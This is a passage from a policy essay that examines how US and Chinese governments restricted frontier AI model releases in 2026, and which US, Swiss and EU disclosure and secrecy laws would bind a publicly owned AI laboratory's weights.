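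Security may not have been the only motive. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a 'supply-chain risk' because it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove also cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that governments can use measures against AI risk as political leverage over companies. The order is weaker evidence of how a state treats dangerous models because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic.

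### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI also had to delay a model, despite its friendlier relations with the administration. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release of GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic switched off its models. On 26 June OpenAI offered the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. There were 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access 'customer by customer'.

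OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a model that was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, and that stayed below the company's highest danger threshold for hacking. OpenAI wrote that this kind of government approval should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including defenders. The company accepted the limits as the fastest route to a general release. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that the general release came on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch.

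Officials asked OpenAI to wait rather than ordering it to, but refusing would have been risky because they had blocked the models of its main competitor, Anthropic, two weeks earlier. They treated a friendly company much like a hostile one, so their dispute with Anthropic probably does not fully explain why they intervened. The government held no shares in OpenAI, although the two sides were discussing a stake.

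### The unpublished American framework

The White House had already begun work on a general procedure. An executive order of 2 June called for voluntary reviews of advanced models before release, and on 4 August officials showed companies a framework for them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security, but that it doesn't clearly define either condition. A developer can submit such a model for up to 30 days before launch, according to Fortune (2026). According to Axios, the review would involve storing the model under high security, keeping detailed logs and limiting which employees can use it.

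CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had not published the framework. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a 'de facto' licensing system. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot easily check whether officials delay a model because it is dangerous or because they dislike the company. The same problem would arise inside a state-owned laboratory, and there would be no separate company to complain in public.

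Open-weight models are exempt from the White House's AI vetting plan, according to three people familiar with the policy cited by Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Axios adds that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after their release. The exemption may not last, because Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering extending the reviews to open models.

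Exempting open-weight models from review seems backwards, since a developer can withdraw a hosted model but not published weights. An American company with a model close to the frontier could avoid a review by publishing the weights. Officials may have thought this unlikely, because the strongest American models are all closed and earn their owners a great deal. Fortune notes that the exemption could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders.

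### The American debate over Chinese open models

The open models that worried Washington most were Chinese, and the reviews would have been of little use against them. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says the framework was 'never going to be the right tool' for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. The framework relies on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, which Chinese developers need much less.

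The United States could forbid its companies to use Chinese models, but it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. A ban would deprive American defenders of models that foreign attackers could still use. It would also raise costs for businesses. In early December 2026, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, partly because they make AI cheaper (Dille 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

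CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the order against Anthropic led foreign customers to look for more predictable suppliers, including Chinese developers of open models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. They compare the episode with GPS, where the United States kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. A state that owned a frontier laboratory would face the same distrust from foreign customers, perhaps more. Publishing the weights would be one of the few ways to convince them that nobody could cut them off.

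### Xi's speech and the releases Beijing allowed

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping called on countries to 'encourage open source and openness' in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Some observers took this as a promise that China would keep publishing its models. Webster points out that Xi then called for stronger awareness of risk and for AI that remains secure and controllable. Xi ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about open source also goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before large language models existed. In Webster's view, Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

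The releases Beijing allowed may be better evidence than Xi's words. Webster reasons that the government could have stopped DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot from publishing their models, so it must not have regarded the releases as an unacceptable risk. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights later that month. Webster's reasoning is plausible, but a government may also fail to act because it is slow or its ministries disagree.

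According to Webster, these releases could bring China prestige, business for its cloud companies, and investment and talent for its developers. Open weights also help because China is short of advanced chips. A Chinese developer may not have enough chips to serve customers and train its next model at the same time, but people who download a model run it on their own hardware. The American government has less need of this benefit, so a state-owned American laboratory would not necessarily publish just because Chinese developers do.

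Webster doubts that fear of dissent will lead Beijing to stop the releases. The largest models need expensive hardware, Chinese developers train political limits into them, and the state already checks identities and monitors what people write online. A serious cyberattack seems more likely to end the releases. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that China might reconsider if somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

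### China's draft export catalogue

On 16 October, three months after the speech, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned or restricted technology exports (Announcement 48 of 2026). Public comments closed on 15 November.

A WeChat account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV explained how the rules would work, and Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, summarises its post. Companies would have to register before exporting a listed technology. For large models, the draft sets three thresholds:

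- more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training
- more than 2 trillion parameters
- a place among the ten most capable models in the world.

A common way to estimate training operations for the first threshold is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. By this estimate, the larger of the original Apertus models, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, required about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or one-sixteenth of the threshold. The second threshold would cover Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, but not China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview, which has 285 billion.

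The third threshold applies to the ten strongest models at any given time, so a model could drop out as others overtake it. A fixed limit on computing or size covers more and more models as the industry grows, including some that are no longer remarkable. The draft's top-ten threshold is close to the idea of marginal risk, although it is based on a model's rank and not on how much harm the model could do.

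Other rules depend on a model's training data or purpose. China would ban the export of large models trained on what it classes as 'core data', and restrict the export of models of any size trained on 'important data'. It would also ban the export of AI agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work. State-owned laboratories are more likely than private ones to train on government data or work for the military, so these rules could restrict them more.

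The controls would not cover hosted access, so a Chinese company could let foreigners use a restricted model through an app, a website or a developer service without registering. Open-source release seems to count as an export, because the WeChat account reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained 'open-source and overseas licensing rights'. The post appeared on 22 October, only six days after the ministries announced the draft and more than three weeks before the comment period ended. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters, and Stan had not verified the post.

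The quick approval suggests that the ministries did not intend to stop the releases, at least for now. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion article, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models but is not doing so. Moonshot did not need to go through this procedure to publish Kimi K3 in July, but it would for a successor of the same size if the draft becomes law.

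Registration might also influence companies less visibly. DeepSeek published its own conditions for releasing weights six weeks after its reported approval. Nobody has shown a connection between the two, but a developer that needs the ministries' consent for its next release has a reason to look careful, whether or not state investors own any of its shares.

The American and Chinese measures treat open weights in opposite ways.

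| Measure | Status | Hosted access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export rule, January 2025 | Withdrawn in May 2025 | Outside the rule, which covered closed weights | Exempt |
| US order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Lifted after 18 days | Licence needed for foreign users | Not at issue |
| US review framework, August 2026 | Voluntary and unpublished | Up to 30 days' review before launch | Exempt |
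| Chinese draft catalogue, October 2026 | Draft | Exempt | Registration for listed models |

The United States and China each aimed their newest controls at the kind of release their own leading companies use. The leading American companies sell hosted access, so the US government reviews hosted releases. China's leading companies publish weights, which the Chinese draft would require developers to register. Hosted access would need no registration, so the draft would give Chinese developers a reason to switch to it. The American framework gives developers a small incentive to publish weights.

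### Rising capability as an explanation

Both governments became more restrictive as models improved. In the American case, a change of party cannot be the reason, because the Trump administration both withdrew an export rule in May 2025 and blocked a model in June 2026. Models became much better at hacking between those dates. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government finding that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model from 18 months earlier. If this trend continues, a state that owned the strongest laboratory would face more pressure to withhold each new model.

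Capability alone does not explain which releases the governments restricted. If two models were equally capable, an official who cared only about danger would worry more about the one with public weights. Yet the US government restricted closed models more than open ones, partly because the best open models were weaker and partly because it had more power over Anthropic and OpenAI than over Moonshot. What a state restricts may depend as much on its power over the developer as on the danger it sees in the model, and a state has the most power over a lab it owns.

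The delays were also short. Customers lost Fable 5 for less than three weeks and waited 13 days for the general release of GPT-5.6, and the framework allows a delay of a month. Open models trail the best closed ones at hacking by roughly four to seven months, so even with a month's delay, the public would get a new ability from a closed model well before an open model caught up.

These decisions are still some evidence of what Washington would do with weights it owned. A government that would not let foreigners use Fable 5 through a monitored service is very unlikely to have published the same model for anyone to download. Its tolerance of other developers' open models does not imply that it would publish one itself. Officials who leave Moonshot alone can blame Moonshot for a later attack, an excuse they would not have if they had approved the release of a government model.

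### Who pays for a restriction

A second explanation is that regulators restrict models readily because the losses fall on others. When the Commerce Department stopped sales of Fable 5, Anthropic lost the revenue and its customers lost the use of the model. The order was aimed at foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not separate the two groups. A government that owned Anthropic would have had to weigh the lost revenue against the danger.

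An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model earns $50 million a day in profit, and suspending it for 20 days would avoid a 0.4% chance of $100 billion in damage. The suspension would avoid an expected $400 million in damage and cost the company $1 billion. Suppose also that officials ignore customers' losses and count only the state's share of the profit.

| State's share of the company | State's loss from the suspension | Decision |
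|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | Suspend |
| 5% | $50 million | Suspend |
| 50% | $500 million | Keep selling |
| 100% | $1 billion | Keep selling |

A 5% stake like the one OpenAI reportedly offered would change little, but the 50% stake in the Sanders bill could reverse the decision. The difference between regulators and owners is smaller in practice, because a government also taxes profits. At the American corporate rate of 21%, it would lose about $210 million in tax from this suspension even if it owned no shares.

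The table covers the sale of hosted access, and its result does not apply to publishing weights. A state that owned the laboratory would lose its income from selling access if it published the weights, while a regulator would lose at most some tax revenue. Ownership should therefore make a state more willing than a regulator to keep a hosted model on sale, and less willing to release the weights.

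The Chinese draft exempts hosted access, which earns money, and controls the release of weights, which mostly does not. The scope of export law explains this more simply than a government interest in companies' income does. Export law covers technology that leaves the country, and under hosted access the weights can stay in China.

Other evidence goes against the idea that regulators restrict freely because they do not bear the losses. Chinese officials would have lost little by blocking Kimi K3, yet they let Moonshot publish it. In the United States, the order did not affect officials' own budget, but more than 100 security researchers complained that it was hampering defensive work, according to Cyber Security News. The government relented within weeks. Regulators may find a restriction easy to impose but hard to maintain against a private company with many customers. A state laboratory's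 customers could complain too, but its managers could not join them as freely as Anthropic's did.

Fable 5 is the closest thing to a direct comparison between an owner and a regulator, because both judged the same model. Anthropic tested it and put it on sale, and the Commerce Department stopped it in June 2026. The two had different information and incentives, so their disagreement doesn't show which was right. If the state had owned Anthropic, the argument would have been within the government, between officials responsible for revenue and those responsible for security. The security officials prevailed over a company worth nearly $1 trillion, and they might have found a state agency easier to overrule.

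### What private laboratories withhold by themselves

Private owners sometimes restrict a model even when doing so loses them sales. Anthropic did this in April, when it limited Mythos to selected partners two months before the government intervened. Some of the secrecy that people would blame on public ownership might therefore occur under private ownership too. In these cases the companies decided first, and the government later made much the same decision about the unrestricted version of Mythos. A Council on Foreign Relations article published after the Fable 5 order nevertheless argued that from now on the government, not companies, will decide whether a model is too dangerous.

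The most recent restriction applied to knowledge rather than a model. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first. They have not named the algorithms or described their methods, but they say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. The two companies are private competitors that withheld the details for security reasons, and neither could easily have sold the discovery.

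A state owner might have been even more secretive, because a state can use such discoveries against other countries. The Cairo Review describes a report that the National Security Agency used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks while the public had no access to the model. The agency handles both code-breaking and the defence of American networks, so a flaw in widely used cryptography is most useful to it while nobody else knows about the flaw. The two companies kept their methods secret but told the public that the flaws existed, which gave everyone a reason to replace the old algorithms. GCHQ, in a comparable position, said nothing about public-key cryptography for 24 years.

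## Which laws on disclosure and secrecy would bind a public lab

A private laboratory can keep a model's weights secret without giving anyone a reason. A US federal agency has less freedom, because anyone can ask for its records and a court can order it to release them. But the disclosure laws make exceptions for national security, and most of these laws bind only the government's own agencies. They would apply most strongly to a model built by federal employees, less to one from a national laboratory run by a contractor, and hardly at all to one from a company in which the government held shares.

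### Copyright in government work

Under the U.S. Code's *Subject matter of copyright*, the US government gets no American copyright in work that its employees do as part of their jobs. If an agency published a model its own staff had trained, anyone in the United States could copy, alter or sell it. The agency could not use copyright to enforce a copyleft licence of the kind CERN came to prefer for its software. (It is also unclear whether weights can have copyright at all, since American law protects only human authorship and a computer calculates the weights.)

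This rule does not require an agency to publish anything, and it leaves several ways to charge for a model. According to a congressional report on the rule, contractors may keep the copyright in work the government pays for, if the agency agrees. The government can also hold copyrights that others transfer to it, so if it bought OpenAI, it would keep any copyrights OpenAI owned. The government can also claim copyright abroad and sell licences there.

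The rule does not apply to the Postal Service, which earns most of its money from customers. Congress could make a similar exception for a state AI company.

### The 1985 directive on research

President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 in September 1985, after several years of argument over how much the Soviet Union was learning from American science. It covers federally funded "fundamental research" at universities and laboratories. Under the directive, the government should leave the results unrestricted as far as possible and classify them if national security requires control. The Bush administration reaffirmed the policy in 2001.

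The directive defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and it excludes proprietary research and product development. A university project like Apertus would probably qualify if it were American, but a nationalised OpenAI probably would not, because OpenAI does not ordinarily publish its best models. The directive therefore mainly protects openness at labs that already publish their work.

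Under the directive, agencies are also supposed to decide whether to classify research before they fund it. That is difficult with AI, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. The directive does not override statutes such as export law, and a president could revoke it.

### Rules on government code

Since 2016 the White House has told agencies to share the software they pay for. *Federal Source Code Policy* (Scott and Rung, 2016) required each agency to publish at least 20% of its new custom-written code during a three-year trial. The policy defines source code as commands 'meant to be read by people', which leaves out model weights.

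The *Source Code Harmonization and Reuse in Information Technology Act* (2024), known as the SHARE IT Act, made part of this policy law. Agencies must share their custom code with one another, but they can keep it in a private repository. The public is entitled only to a description of the code, including any contract number. An earlier draft from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee listed public access to federally funded code among its aims, but the final act has no such clause.

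The act defines source code as commands in a programming language, so model weights do not fit the definition. But it also covers 'artifacts required to develop, build, test, and deploy the code', which might include weights. It exempts classified code, code for national security systems and anything that intelligence agencies develop.

The closest thing to an American rule on publishing weights is a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It tells agencies to share custom AI code with one another, 'including models and model weights', and to publish AI code as open source where practicable. The instruction to publish does not mention weights separately, but its most natural reading includes them.

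An agency can refuse to publish if a law or contract forbids it, or if release would create 'an identifiable risk' to national security, public safety or the agency's own work. A laboratory with a dangerous model could easily use these exceptions. A laboratory that wanted to protect its sales would find it harder, because lost revenue is not one of them, though it might argue that losing the income would put its programmes at risk.

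The memorandum does not apply to government laboratories run by contractors, and it gives the public no rights, so a journalist could not sue an agency for ignoring it. Agencies can be more open than the memorandum requires. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, requires staff to develop new custom code in public unless they can justify an exception (GSA, 2026).

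### The Freedom of Information Act

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives the public a right of access to federal agency records that courts can enforce. Anyone may request a record without explaining why. A successful request for a model's weights would in effect be an open-weight release, because the agency would have little basis for refusing them to the next person who asked, and the first recipient could post them online.

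The Freedom of Information Act has nine exemptions in the U.S. Code. According to the Congressional Research Service (2020), these allow but do not require agencies to withhold information. An agency may use an exemption only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure.

One exemption covers trade secrets and commercial information "obtained from a person", which means someone outside the federal government. An agency that trained its own model could not use this exemption to protect its sales. It could try other exemptions, but asking Congress for a specific one would be safest.

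An agency that considered its weights dangerous but had not classified them would also have trouble withholding them under FOIA. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that the Navy could not use the exemption for internal personnel rules to withhold data and maps about explosives stored at a base in Washington State. The Court noted that the government had other ways to protect such information, including classification. FOIA can therefore give officials a reason to classify a model that they would otherwise have kept secret without classifying it.

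It is also unclear whether weights count as a 'record'. In 1993 John Gilmore asked the Department of Energy for CLERVER, a video-conferencing program from Sandia National Laboratories, which he planned to put on the internet. In *Gilmore v. US Dept. of Energy* (1998), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that CLERVER was not an agency record, partly because it revealed nothing about how the department worked or made decisions. Under an old Defense Nuclear Agency rule, which Chan Robles reproduces, software was normally not a record either.

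But the same ruling mentions a case in which another court counted a program as a record, because people needed it to understand an agency's data. By that reasoning, a journalist would have a stronger argument for obtaining the weights of a model that decided benefit claims than those of a general chatbot.

### Classification

Officials classify information under an executive order that President Obama issued in 2009. The categories it covers include cryptology and scientific or technological matters relating to national security (U.S. Right to Know, 2023). A model that was good at finding software flaws or breaking codes could easily qualify.

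Under the order, officials may classify information only if they expect its disclosure to damage national security, and they may not do so to avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. A state laboratory therefore could not lawfully classify a model just to protect its revenue. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* explains that FOIA exempts classified information only if it is 'in fact properly classified', so a court can review the classification. But judges usually accept officials' predictions of harm.

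Classification also lasts a long time. Officials should set a date or event for it to end, and if they cannot, it normally lasts ten years. Open models trail the best closed ones at hacking by only a few months, so a classified model could stay secret for years after the public had an equally capable one.

Ownership matters because officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. They generally cannot classify weights that a company trained with its own money. Nuclear weapons data are an exception, because their secrecy rules also bind private inventors. If a federal agency trained the model, or a contractor trained it for the government, this limit would not apply. Shareholders do not own a company's files, so the 50% government stake in the Sanders bill probably would not by itself let officials classify the company's weights.

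### Secrecy orders and export controls

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private developers as well as public labs. It lets the patent office order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency believes that publication would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it repeatedly. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received an order for an encryption device. The government withdrew it within months, after he protested publicly.

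Secrecy orders apply to inventions in patent applications. A developer might try to patent a new way of training models, but it would have little reason to put the weights in an application. The orders could therefore slow the spread of methods more than finished models.

Export controls can cover weights directly, but the main American regulations do not apply to unclassified technology or software that is already public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights, but only if they apply at the right points.

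A government that owned the weights could keep them secret by not publishing them, so it would hardly need export controls for that. But the controls could help it refuse a FOIA request. A separate statute lets the Defense Department withhold technical data with military or space uses if exporting it would require a licence. The department could therefore keep a model it built secret without classifying it.

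### Whether weights are speech

A government that forbids a private developer to publish weights may face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission to publish.

The best precedents come from disputes over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and officials told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that his code was speech and that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The court later withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the case ended without a final answer. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

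These rulings may not extend to a large model's weights, which are numbers that nobody writes one by one or can read as a programmer reads source code. But researchers exchange weights to study and improve one another's work, much as programmers exchange code. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that what AI models produce is speech rather than conduct. Even if that is correct, a right to publish a model's answers does not automatically include a right to publish the model.

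*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats whether the First Amendment protects weights as an open question, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court set out such protections in 1965, when it required film censors to decide quickly and courts to review their decisions promptly. A licensing system would be easier to challenge if its criteria were unpublished, as they are in the American review framework of 2026.

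A court could also accept that weights are speech and still rule against the developer. In 2001 a third appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld a ban on distributing it because the ban targeted what the program did. A government might use the same reasoning to defend a narrow rule on models that help people attack computer networks.

The First Amendment would not help someone who wanted the government to publish its own model. It limits what the government can do to other people's speech, and the Supreme Court has held that it gives the public no general right to government information. An engineer at a federal laboratory could not rely on it to publish the weights either, because the Court ruled in 2006 that it does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. A government that took over a laboratory would therefore remove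 the party most likely to challenge its secrecy in court. But people who had already downloaded an earlier model could still claim a right to share it.

A partly government-owned company would probably keep its own right to free speech. In 1995 the Supreme Court treated Amtrak, the passenger railway, as part of the government for First Amendment purposes because Congress had created it for public ends and the government had permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. The Sanders bill falls short of that test because the government would hold only half the votes, in companies that private founders had created. But the government's directors could still persuade the rest of the board not to publish. Because that would be the company's own decision, the government could obtain a restriction that a court might have struck down if the government had imposed it directly.

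### A journalist asks for the weights

If a journalist sent a FOIA request for the weights of a strong model trained by a publicly owned laboratory, the answer would depend on the laboratory's legal form.

| | Federal agency | National laboratory run by a contractor | Company half owned by a federal fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does FOIA bind the laboratory? | Yes | No, but it binds the department that funds it | Probably not |
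| Main legal question | Are the weights a record, and are they classified? | Does the government own or control the weights? | Does the government run the company day to day? |
| Who decides first | The agency | The department | The company |
| Who can overrule that decision | A federal court | A federal court | A court, if it finds that the company is an agency |
| Likely answer for a harmless model | Uncertain, with the best chance of release | Refusal if the contractor holds the rights | Refusal |
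| Likely answer for a dangerous model | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |

The journalist would start from a strong position at the federal agency, because the agency made and controls the model and would have to justify withholding the weights in court. Its main argument for withholding the weights of a harmless model would be that they are not a record. Officials would probably have already classified a dangerous model. If they had not, the executive order would still allow them to classify it after the request arrived, as long as a senior official was personally involved.

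FOIA also requires an agency to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the secret part. Weights are hard to divide this way, but the journalist might instead get test results and emails about the release decision, which could show whether officials worried about danger or about money.

At the national laboratory, the result would depend on the contract. In the CLERVER case, the Department of Energy's contract with Sandia made most records government property but let Sandia ask to keep the rights to software that it planned to sell. The department agreed to this five months before Gilmore's request and kept only a licence to use the program. The court held that a licence did not give the department enough control to make CLERVER an agency record. According to the Department of Justice, the judge added that the Department of Energy could have withheld the program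 as commercial information in any case. If Sandia had not asked for the rights, the government might have owned the software, and the argument about control would have failed.

The department still gives similar answers. In a case about other Sandia records, the Department of Energy (2024) told a requester that it had no relevant agency records, because any that existed would belong to the contractor. The Department of Energy's *In the Matter of John Vistica* (2026) concerned documents that companies had submitted to Idaho National Laboratory on the design of a nuclear power system. The department's appeals office found that the lab's contractor owned them. To decide whether the department controlled them, the office considered whether the contractor meant to give up control, whether the department could use and dispose of them freely, whether department staff had read or relied on them,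 and whether they were in the department's files. The department could inspect and copy the documents, but the office decided that this did not amount to control.

The journalist could have a stronger case on the same questions if department staff used the laboratory's model every day and kept a copy of the weights on their own computers. A contractor that wanted to avoid FOIA would therefore have a reason to offer the department hosted access instead of the weights.

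The half-owned company would be the hardest to reach under FOIA. The law covers "Government controlled" corporations, but courts look for close supervision, and government money or a few board seats are not enough. The *Gilmore* ruling contrasts two earlier cases. The Red Cross was not an agency, although the government could appoint eight of its 50 governors. The mortgage company Freddie Mac was an agency because it had a federal charter, a board appointed by the president, and employees who counted as federal officers. A half-owned company like OpenAI would have private staff and a board only half chosen by the government, so courts would probably treat it like the Red Cross.

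The journalist could send a second request to the public commission that held the shares, since the commission would probably count as an agency. The request might produce board papers with the trade secrets removed, but the commission would have no reason to hold a copy of the weights. Congress could make the lab itself answer FOIA requests as a condition of the public stake. It already requires this of Amtrak in any year the railway receives a federal subsidy.

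Even a successful request might take so long that the weights would be outdated. John Vistica first asked for the Idaho documents in August 2025 and lost his final appeal within the department 11 months later, before any lawsuit. Gilmore waited more than four years for a ruling. At the current pace, open models would probably have caught up before the journalist's case reached court. FOIA requests are more likely to produce old weights than new ones, though the old ones would still be useful to historians and researchers.

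### Switzerland and the European Union

Switzerland has gone further than the United States in requiring public bodies to publish software. Under a law in force since January 2024, federal authorities must publish the source code of software they develop, or pay others to develop, for their official work. Anyone can use, change and share it without paying a licence fee. Authorities must publish the code even if nobody requests it, and the duty covers all such software rather than a 20% target. There are exceptions for security and for the rights of third parties, such as a supplier that owns part of the program.

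The Swiss law is a weak guarantee of open weights. It refers only to source code, so a court or the government would have to decide whether weights count as source code. It also applies mainly to the central federal administration, so the universities behind Apertus probably published their model by choice. If a Swiss ministry built a model that was good at hacking, it could keep the model secret under the security exception. It would have a much weaker case for keeping a model secret to raise revenue, because the law forbids licence fees and allows authorities to charge only for extra services such as support.

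The European Union's Open Data Directive of 2019 generally requires public bodies to let people reuse documents that are already accessible, usually for free or at the cost of supplying them. It does not create a right to see documents, which depends mostly on national law. Its exceptions include national security, defence, trade secrets and other people's intellectual property.

The directive is not meant to cover computer programs, although member states can choose to include them. It might still cover weights, because they are closer to data than to a program. The directive has a separate rule for publicly funded research data, which it defines to include material that researchers need to check a result. Weights fit that description fairly well. But the right to reuse research data applies only once the data is in a public repository, so a university could avoid the rule by never publishing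 the weights.

State companies have even more freedom. The directive covers only those in certain sectors, such as energy and transport, and does not oblige them to allow reuse. It also excludes documents connected with activities in which they face direct competition. A European government that owned a company selling access to AI models could therefore keep the model weights secret for commercial reasons without breaking these rules. A Swiss ministry would need to cite a security risk or someone else's rights.
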